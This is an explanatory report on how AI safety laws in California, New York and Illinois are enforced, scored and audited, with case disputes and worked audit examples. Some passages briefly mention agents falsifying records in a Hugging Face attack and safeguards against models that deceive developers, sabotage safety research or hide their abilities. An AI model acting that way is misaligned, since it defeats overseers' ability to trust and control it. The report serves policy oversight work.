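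Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a framework for legal compliance and kept a separate policy of their own. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and it sorts models into tiers by ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains its voluntary policy and describes what the company thinks good practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

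OpenAI (2026) followed on 28 May with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU Code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

Companies have good reasons to keep their own safety policies separate from the frameworks that California law requires. OpenAI notes that its own policy may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on a legal computing threshold. A company might also want to try an ambitious safeguard before it knows whether the safeguard will work, and it might stop announcing such attempts if each one became a legal duty.

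But the split also lets a company put its firmest promises in the document that is hardest to enforce. Gallagher considers Anthropic's compliance framework much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy and complains that the framework attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. When Anthropic announced the framework, it argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning transparency practices they had adopted voluntarily. Two months after the law took effect, Anthropic revised the Responsible Scaling Policy to drop its pledge to pause. It announced the change publicly, but under its own classification, the law did not require it to follow that policy.

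OpenAI's legal framework has some firm content. The company will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It treats a single effort to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. For cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, it sets out three risk tiers each, but it only describes them in words, with no test scores attached. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation. Many other provisions are hard to break:

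| Provision in OpenAI's framework | What an outsider could establish | An invented version that is easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Nothing, because OpenAI complies whether or not it asks anyone | Two outside evaluators test every model that reaches Tier 2, and the system card names them |
| OpenAI uses "appropriate safety mitigations" | That an expert disagrees with OpenAI's choice | At Tier 2 for cyberattacks, a monitor that can stop the model covers all internal use |
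| Models undergo "a suite of scalable evaluations" before deployment | That OpenAI ran some tests before release | OpenAI runs every test in the annex on the version it releases |
| OpenAI publishes material changes within 30 days | Whether it was late, if the date of the change is known | No change applies to a model until OpenAI has published it |

The law can still apply to a voluntary policy in some cases. Its ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk applies whichever document they appear in, so a company could be liable for falsely claiming to have carried out a review that its voluntary policy called for. The Attorney General might also argue that a detailed voluntary policy is a "frontier AI framework" whatever the company calls it, because the statute defines the term as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. That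 argument appears to be untested.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework, so the dispute concerned the Preparedness Framework.

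GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, that level also required safeguards against misalignment that would stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

The system card gives some support to this. OpenAI summarised an internal "Safeguards Report" on people misusing the model for cyberattacks, but it had no equivalent report showing that it had the risk of a misaligned model causing harm inside the company under control. It monitored internal use only after the model had acted, and it acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks.

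OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model with High cyber capability could also work independently over long periods. OpenAI had no robust test for that ability, so it relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement, and found no sign of the ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project said that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

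OpenAI also applied two different standards of evidence. It had no definitive proof that the model was High for cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. For long-range autonomy, it accepted the absence of evidence as enough to treat the model as lacking that capability. If it had applied the more cautious cybersecurity standard to both, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

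The good-faith exception might not help OpenAI much. It protects statements, such as OpenAI's claim that it complied, but the statute has no good-faith exception for failing to follow the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required. Dated minutes would help OpenAI if they showed that its safety advisers adopted the narrower reading before they saw the model's results, and would help its critics if they showed that the advisers adopted it afterwards.

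The Midas Project itself cannot take the question to court. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no enforcement action over the release appears to be public.

### Two other disputes

On 12 February, a week after the Codex release, Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher reports that the new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, that the existing evaluations of that model applied, and that Google had also run further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running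 on 3.1 Pro from the start.

The suspicion is unproven, but it exposes a weakness in the law. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" model, but the developer sets the criteria for a substantial modification in its own framework. Google could confirm or dispel the suspicion by publishing identifiers for the model behind the updated Deep Think and the model it had evaluated.

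The July attack on Hugging Face led to a different accusation. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that one of the models involved seemed to meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI has to halt development until it has stronger safeguards. By then, however, OpenAI's legally required framework was the Frontier Governance Framework. Its highest cyber tier describes much the same abilities, but no tier by itself requires a halt, and OpenAI can continue development if the remaining risk is found acceptable. Even if the critics were right about the model, OpenAI might have broken only the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary.

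It is also unclear whether the attack was a "critical safety incident" that OpenAI had to report to California. Most categories of incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Some of the agents falsified records, and the benchmark was designed to test hacking rather than deception, but lawyers could dispute whether the category's other conditions were met. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked California in August to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and evaluation.

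### Who verifies the claims

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote before the law took effect, argues that SB 53 "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". The group expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Codex dispute fits that description well, since a watchdog read a system card, a journalist asked questions and the Attorney General's office declined to comment.

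The most thorough study of how to carry out the law is more optimistic. In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 10 November 2026, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 co-authors argue that governments face an evidence dilemma: early rules may lock in policies that don't work, while late ones may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims.

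Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors say California's main early choices include how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. They expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The law's first months fit that expectation. Once a company has published a loosely worded framework and released several models under it, officials will find it harder to insist that the same words require more.

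They share some of the critics' concerns about verification. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They describe SB 53 as a first step and think more should follow. The statute's text supports that caution, since the law so far relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but no agency has to compare a transparency report with the company's test records or test a model itself.

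The study discloses that one of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI.

The law's strongest tool for checking compliance may be its protection for whistleblowers. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the law, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a problem monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter. An employee could reveal a skipped test that no published document would show, though the tip is useful only if the company's framework promised that test.

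### Flexibility and minimum standards

Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, the adviser who moved to OpenAI, has argued that the law's lack of prescriptive standards is a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. Singer and Phillips-Robins also describe the law as a flexible structure that companies can fill in as they develop better practices.

Gallagher accepts that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but she objects to letting the companies write them. She points to American accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the rules. If a company wrote itself a weak framework, an auditor checking the company against it would probably find that it had complied. California's two new laws on AI auditors don't change that, since they regulate the auditors but don't require audits, according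 to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

A numerical limit is checkable only if the framework also states which models it covers. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

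California could discourage vague promises without choosing which tests companies run. For each of the ten subjects, the state could issue guidance asking a company to name at least one event that would count as a breach, or to say openly that it makes no firm commitment. The Attorney General could announce that the office will interpret ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, unless the company clarified it before the release. The office could also seek only a token penalty for a minor lapse that a company discloses itself. The statute already ties the penalty to severity, and this policy would make it less risky for a company to make 20 specific promises instead of two. Making minimum contents compulsory would probably take a new law, because SB 53 doesn't explicitly give any agency the power to set them.

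On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law, but if the legislature adopted them, a company could no longer limit its legal duties by writing a weak framework.

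Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It takes effect a year later, on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (both 2026). SB 53 has no registration requirement, so outsiders in California have to work out from a company's revenue and computing power whether it must publish a framework.

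## What outsiders can establish from published documents

SB 53 leaves outsiders to compare what a company promised with what it published. The Midas Project did this for individual releases. Researchers have also tried it on a much larger scale without seeing companies' internal records. They broke promises into small items and scored many companies on each one.

### Sixteen companies and the White House pledges

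Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator. Only a few indicators concern safety tests, and the others cover subjects such as watermarking, bug bounties, privacy and education.

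The researchers used only information that the companies had released by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so each company largely controlled its own score. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

These scores are outdated, since they were assigned when the companies' leading models included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before SB 53 took effect and before the EU's AI Office could enforce its rules. The method is still worth studying, because anyone who scores companies on published documents has to decide how to interpret a missing document.

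### How one promise became a score

The White House text commits companies to internal red-teaming "in areas including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". To earn the point for this, a company's documents had to distinguish internal from external red-teaming and show that the internal work covered at least those three areas. Seven of the 16 companies earned it. These are some of the decisions:

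| Company | What the raters found in its documents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal red-teaming before release, covering all three areas | 1 |
| Amazon | Staff manually red-team its AI systems | 1 |
| Adobe | Internal red-teaming of its image generator, with the risk areas unclear | 0 |
| Apple | Manual and automatic red-teaming, with no mention of risk areas | 0 |
| IBM | Red-teaming by company volunteers, with no evidence that it covered the three areas | 0 |
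| Stability AI | Red-teaming, with no distinction between internal and external work | 0 |
| Cohere | Nothing relevant | 0 |

At least four of the nine zeros therefore went to companies that had described some red-teaming. Apple may never have tested for national security risks, or it may have tested for them and either left this out of its technical report or described it in a document the raters didn't find. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept its promises without publishing any evidence.

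Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 of 100 companies do the required red-teaming and that 60 percent of those 70 publish enough to earn the point. The other 30 companies never earn it. Then 42 companies score 1 and 58 score 0, but 28 of those 58 did the work, so about half of the zeros are misleading. If 95 percent of the 70 published enough, only about one zero in ten would be misleading.

A zero is therefore strong evidence of a broken promise only if a company that kept the promise would almost certainly have said so. That condition probably doesn't hold for the security of model weights, where most of the companies scored zero, because a detailed description could help a thief. Silence is stronger evidence when a company has a legal duty to publish, like the one in SB 53.

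A score of 1 can also mislead, because it relies on the company's word, and a company that exaggerated its red-teaming could earn the point. The raters' explanation for Amazon's point doesn't mention the three risk areas, although they marked other companies down for leaving those out.

### When silence breaks the promise

A company that publishes no evidence of a safety test may still have run it, so missing evidence usually doesn't show that the company broke a commitment to test. It does show a broken commitment if the company promised to publish the evidence. The White House commitments included a promise to publish, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on the indicator for reporting safety evaluations.

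The 11 companies that scored zero did not necessarily break the pledge. To earn the point, a company had to report tests for severe dangers, such as weapons or risks to children. Cohere had published results on toxicity and bias, but the raters considered these insufficient. The pledge also let companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish, and those might be the results the raters were looking for.

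The pledge may also not have covered the model that was scored. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, which for Microsoft was Phi-4. Microsoft scored zero for reporting safety evaluations, but Phi-4 is a small model, arguably not powerful enough to be covered by the July 2023 pledge that Microsoft had signed.

To accuse a company on the basis of a low score, a critic therefore has to show that the promise covered the model and required publication, and that the company had no valid reason to withhold the information. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough to show that a company had kept them. They also suggest that companies publish a report on their actions six months after making a commitment. They praise an Anthropic web page that lists each commitment beside the company's actions, but note that such a page doesn't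 prove the actions were sufficient.

### Twelve frameworks and a ceiling of 54 percent

Missing evidence is less of a problem when outsiders are studying the document itself. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored the texts of twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

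The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice seen at any of the twelve companies on each criterion. No company earned this score, just as none earned the "Best Current Practice" score in the grading of three model reports.

The gap was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Combined best practice scored 75 percent, and the median was 20 percent. For analysing and evaluating risk, combined best practice scored only 39 percent. Companies could improve their governance by copying one another, but for much of risk analysis no company had written an adequate model for the others.

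The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the criteria come from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. But some of the gaps could be filled with little new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

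A zero here means that the company's framework doesn't mention such an officer, so outsiders can't hold the company to having one. The company might still have one. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. According to the study, vague commitments make it difficult to predict a company's decisions or determine whether it has kept its word.

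### Why the Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about their models, from training data to use after release. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

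Much of the fall since 2024, which Wan and colleagues describe as a deterioration, may come from changes in the Index. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new and nine were unchanged. The researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, and now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

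Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI joined the Index in 2025. Their arrival explains only part of the fall, because the scores of six returning companies also dropped, by an average of 15.5 points. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

The way the researchers collected information may explain some of these losses. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted reports about their own practices, and each published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 only seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Mistral and Anthropic, from public sources. Mistral's score might have fallen because it did not submit a report, even if its practices had not changed.

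The best evidence of a real decline comes from disclosures that a company stopped making. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The companies usually disclosed their tests of capabilities and risks, but often gave too little information for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model scored well because it was capable or because it had memorized the answers.

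Only five of the 100 indicators are in the group on risks, so a company can score well without saying much about severe dangers. IBM, for example, scored 95 but was one of the Seoul signatories missing from METR's list of safety frameworks. In the White House study, IBM also earned no point for reporting safety evaluations, because its report left out results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

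One of the five risk indicators may penalise caution, because it requires a developer to disclose the code and prompts that would let others repeat its risk evaluations. A developer that gave its most dangerous biology prompts only to a government institute would probably not get the point, although the Canadian guidance and STREAM both accept that arrangement.

### A machine-readable record for every score

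The first three projects relied heavily on people reading documents. *Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026 by researchers in the EvalEval Coalition, describes a system that collects published test results in a standard format that software can search. The system covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

Each record links a score to the model, the test, the settings and the party that reported it. The system also places every score in a hierarchy of five levels. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" becomes:

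| Level | What it identifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that combines several benchmarks, if the score comes from one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of that test | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Without the lower levels, a reader might compare this score with one from the full MATH test or from a different subject. The system also has to match different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4".

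Three of the four signals in each record show whether any settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, and whether the developer or an independent party reported the score.

The fourth signal indicates that scores may not be comparable. If two reports of the same model on the same test differ by more than 5 percent, the system flags the difference and lists the settings that varied. Suppose a developer reports 58 percent on a hacking test and an outside laboratory reports 70 percent. The laboratory might have allowed the model many more tokens, according to the record, which would suggest that the developer had not drawn out the model's full ability.

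The 5 percent threshold is the same for every test and doesn't account for chance. If it means five percentage points, a difference of two answers on a 33-question test would be flagged, while a difference of 40 answers on a 1,000-question test would not. A flag is a reason to look at the settings, and two unflagged scores don't necessarily agree.

### What the records left out

Of the 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric in the records, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The system counts only a few settings as basic, such as the maximum length of the model's answer. For tests of agents, every record lacked the evaluation plan and its limits.

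The researchers found 180 model-benchmark pairs that both a developer and an independent party had reported. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the independent records contained 16.6 percent of them on average.

Only 1.8 percent of model and benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, so readers can rarely check a developer's score against someone else's. In 94 of the 181 groups of results where several organisations had used the same metric, scores differed by more than the threshold. These groups are a tiny and probably unrepresentative part of the collection.

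A missing setting also doesn't prove that the developer concealed it. The system takes its results from evaluation software, leaderboards and community contributions. If a developer gave a setting on page 90 of a system card and nobody entered it into one of those sources, the record would presumably lack it. At least one field, on whether a model or benchmark is still in use, is new to the system, so it's unsurprising that every record left it blank.

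EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, a guide to the system, overstates what an undisclosed detail shows by calling it a claim "deliberately not made". A developer may have forgotten the detail or published it somewhere the system didn't search. The paper more cautiously attributes the gaps to the public record.

The format could still be very useful for checking commitments. If a developer also used it to publish a list of the tests its safety framework promises, software could quickly identify every promised test that has no published result. The system also keeps dated snapshots and makes corrections only in later ones, so a developer can't quietly replace an old score. But many of the most important safety tests would be missing, because developers keep the questions private and may report only a summary.

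### Raters, weights and replies

Two people scored each item independently in both the White House study and the Transparency Index. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the White House scores and 89.4 percent of the Index scores. These figures overstate how consistent the raters were, because two people awarding points at random would agree about half the time. Assuming the raters awarded points at roughly the final rates, they achieved about 51 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance in the White House study and 78 percent in the Index.

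The raters who scored companies on their White House commitments initially disagreed on 117 scores, an average of about seven of the 30 for each company. They settled these disagreements by discussion, but seven is large compared with the gaps between companies. Google, for example, finished ahead of Microsoft by one point out of 30.

The order of those two companies also depends on the weighting. The headline scores give each indicator equal weight, which puts Google at 77 percent and Microsoft at 73. Wang and colleagues also published averages that give each of the eight commitments equal weight, which puts Microsoft at 74 percent and Google at 72. Neither method is wrong, but the second gives each of the two indicators on bug bounties 3.5 times as much weight as each of the seven on public reporting.

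Companies whose flagship models produced no audio or images automatically received all four points for watermarking, without taking any action. Excluding those points would have lowered Cohere's score from 43 percent to 35.

Published scores can contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues give the average for model-weight security as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results. The whole difference comes from Palantir's score, which is zero in the text but three out of three in the table. Anyone could find this discrepancy because the researchers published every score with a reason and a source.

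Company replies can correct some scoring errors. Wan and colleagues sent each company its initial scores and gave it a week to respond. On average, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. The White House researchers describe no such exchange, so some of the zeros they gave might have changed if the companies had been able to point to other documents.

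The Index also tested how much human researchers miss. For the six companies that had not filed reports, an AI agent found relevant information the researchers had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on an average of eight. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so experts still had to check its results.

These projects are not fully independent. Kevin Klyman, for example, is an author of the White House study, the Index and *Evaluation Cards*, and the White House study based its method on the first edition of the Index. Their shared finding that companies disclose too little is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding from three unrelated teams would be.

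### Publishing for the score

Public scoring can lead companies to disclose more. In response to the 2024 edition of the Index, companies published new information, and some set up internal processes for producing the reports. But the incentive seems limited. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 edition all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

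A company that wants a better score will start with the easiest points. Nine of the 13 companies in the Index named their computing provider, for instance, an easy disclosure for most of them. Apple might have earned the White House point for internal red-teaming by adding one sentence that listed the risk areas it already tested, which would have been useful to readers but would not have improved the testing.

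The EvalEval Coalition encourages this kind of improvement. It gives each model a badge showing the share of its record that the developer has documented, such as 14 of 39 items, and advises developers in its guide that reporting more is the fastest way to improve their page. Most of the items it requests, including random seeds and the version of the testing software, would help a checker. But as with STREAM, a developer could leave out a worrying test without lowering its percentage.

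### Which of the four questions these projects can answer

The four projects are best at checking whether a developer ran the evaluation it promised. They can show that a company claims to have run a test, or that it has published nothing about a promise it made. Neither finding proves what the company did, but the second gives a journalist or regulator a specific question to ask. Looking for a result for each test named in each company's framework would be more useful than another overall percentage, but none of the projects does this.

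Published documents are much weaker evidence of whether a company tested the right model. In the White House study, Google's flagship was Gemini, but the source listed for Google's point on appropriate uses appears to be the model card for Gemma, a separate family of Google models. A machine-readable record can reduce such mix-ups, but it can't show that a company tested an earlier snapshot under the same name.

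Readers usually cannot judge from these records whether a developer tested well enough, because so few include the test settings. A much higher score from an outside laboratory would suggest that the developer elicited the model's abilities poorly, but readers can rarely make that comparison.

Published documents provide the least evidence about whether an evaluation result determined the release decision. The framework scores cover what companies said they would do, and one Index indicator measures whether a company discloses its risk thresholds. If a company publishes both a threshold and the model's evaluation score, a reader can sometimes spot a release that seems to break the rule. But only someone with access to the company's internal records could tell whether executives saw the score before they approved the release.

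## Illinois's audit requirement: what an auditor needs to see

From 2028, independent auditors in Illinois will have a legal right to inspect internal records that the public can't see. The state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), which describes the audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

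### What the law requires

The audit requirement applies to large frontier developers, which Illinois defines by computing power and revenue, as California does in SB 53. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets that definition, whichever is later.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the law. That section covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and a ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the section on safety frameworks. It requires a company to comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to compare the company's conduct with the commitments in its framework. The 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents is in a different section,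 so the auditor does not have to check whether the company met it.

The duties to have a framework and to have an audit begin on the same day, so the first auditors can't find that a company broke its framework duty in 2027. The audit clause also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company that hired its auditor in December 2028 might not publish a report until well into 2029.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's results.

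In return, the auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. METR had no such right when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. The company can require the auditor to read the material on company premises and can forbid notes or copies. The access clause does not mention staff interviews or use of the model itself, and lawyers could disagree about whether a model counts as "materials".

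The lead auditor must sign a report that states whether the company "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report must also list the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed.

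| Who | What they get | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The full report | It must keep a copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years |
| The public | A high-level summary and a redacted copy | Within 30 days of the company receiving the report |
| The Attorney General and the state emergency management agency | The redacted copy, with access to the report on request, still subject to permitted redactions | The same 30 days for the redacted copy |

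The company therefore decides what to remove from a report about itself, although it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. The law exempts any unredacted copy held by state officials from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials might obtain one. But the audit clause does not require the company to give them one.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Senate's version of the bill, posted on the Illinois General Assembly's website, applies these penalties to a company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework.

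### What California and the White House accord add

California has begun to regulate AI auditors, though it doesn't require an audit. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law must register with the state from 1 January 2029. Auditors may not examine systems they designed, and they may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked at that company on the subject of the audit. They must keep the evidence for their findings for at least ten years and disclose anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess. Licensed accountants can largely follow their own profession's rules instead. Auditors have to list the California laws they work under, so an audit under Illinois law alone would probably not require registration.

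California's SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which must show that they can assess the dangers of an AI system, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). No company has to hire one. The original bill gave companies a strong incentive to do so by granting them civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a company has less to gain from finding a lenient certifier.

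On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord that includes an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord could bring auditors into these companies before 2028, but nobody can enforce it in court. It probably couldn't replace the Illinois audit either, because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules only if the federal document requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

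### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor might ask whether a company follows its own framework, whether its public statements are accurate, or whether its safeguards are adequate. Each question calls for different records:

| Question | Records the auditor needs | What would count against the company |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company follow its framework? | Every dated version of the framework, the evaluation plan as it stood before testing, a list of all test runs, dated approvals, the log of exceptions, and interviews with the testers | A promised test is missing or late, or somebody without authority waived it |
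| Are its statements accurate? | Unredacted reports, the run records and transcripts behind each published result, identifiers for the tested and released models, and interviews with the people who wrote the reports | The records contradict a published claim |
| Are its safeguards adequate? | Direct access to the model with and without safeguards, full red-teaming reports, logs of incidents and near misses, and interviews with staff who disagreed with the release | The auditor gets dangerous help from the released model |

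A company can do well on one question and badly on another. If it skips a promised test and admits this in its model report, it has violated its framework but reported accurately. If it promises an easy biology quiz, runs it on time and publishes the true score, it has followed its framework and reported accurately, but its safeguards may still be far too weak.

The Illinois audit clearly covers the first question. It also covers much of the second, because the ban on misleading statements is in the section that the auditor checks. It covers little of the third. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as "examining model risks and mitigations", which is broader than the statute's wording. The framework must describe how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, and the auditor can check that the review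 took place. The statute does not require the auditor to repeat the review or agree with the result.

Interviews matter even for the first question, because people don't write everything down. Suppose the exception log is empty after a year with 12 rushed releases. The company may have followed every rule, or its managers may have approved exceptions in conversation. The auditor could ask several testers separately whether anyone ever told them to skip or shorten a test.

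### Checking one claim

In an invented example set in 2028, a company writes in its model report, "All required evaluations were finished before release." The company launched the model publicly on 16 June. Its framework requires six tests on the version it releases, unless the head of evaluations signs an exception. An executive must also consider all the results before approving a release.

| Record | What the auditor finds | What follows |
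|---|---|---|
| Release date, from the customer access log | Forty preview customers started using the model in their businesses on 12 June | The tests had to be finished before 12 June, not 16 June |
| Evaluation plan, dated 22 May | It lists all six tests | The plan matches the framework |
| Model version | The company released version R7. Five tests used R7, but the cyber test used the earlier R6 | The cyber test needs an exception |
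| Exception log | The head of evaluations approved the use of R6 on 9 June | No finding on the cyber test |
| Evaluation log | Five tests were complete by 10 June. The biology test stopped running on 10 June, but graders finished marking it on 14 June | **Finding:** one required test was unfinished at release |
| Sign-off | The executive approved the release on 11 June | **Finding:** the executive approved it without the biology result |

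Whether the claim is true depends on the release date. Illinois defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is research, development or evaluation. The preview customers were using the model for ordinary work, so giving them access counts as deployment. If they had been outside testers, the release date would have been 16 June and the claim would have been true. The second finding would not change, because the executive would still have signed three days before the biology score existed.

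Both findings would stand even if the biology score were low, because the company had promised to have the result before deciding, but the score would affect how serious they were. An auditor might decide that a two-day delay on one test out of six was not a "material" deviation and that the company had "substantially complied", since the law doesn't define either term. The report would be more useful if the auditor still described the lapse and let readers judge it.

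If the company honestly believed that a preview was not a release, a good-faith exception like California's could protect it from a penalty for the false claim, but not from a penalty for failing to follow its framework.

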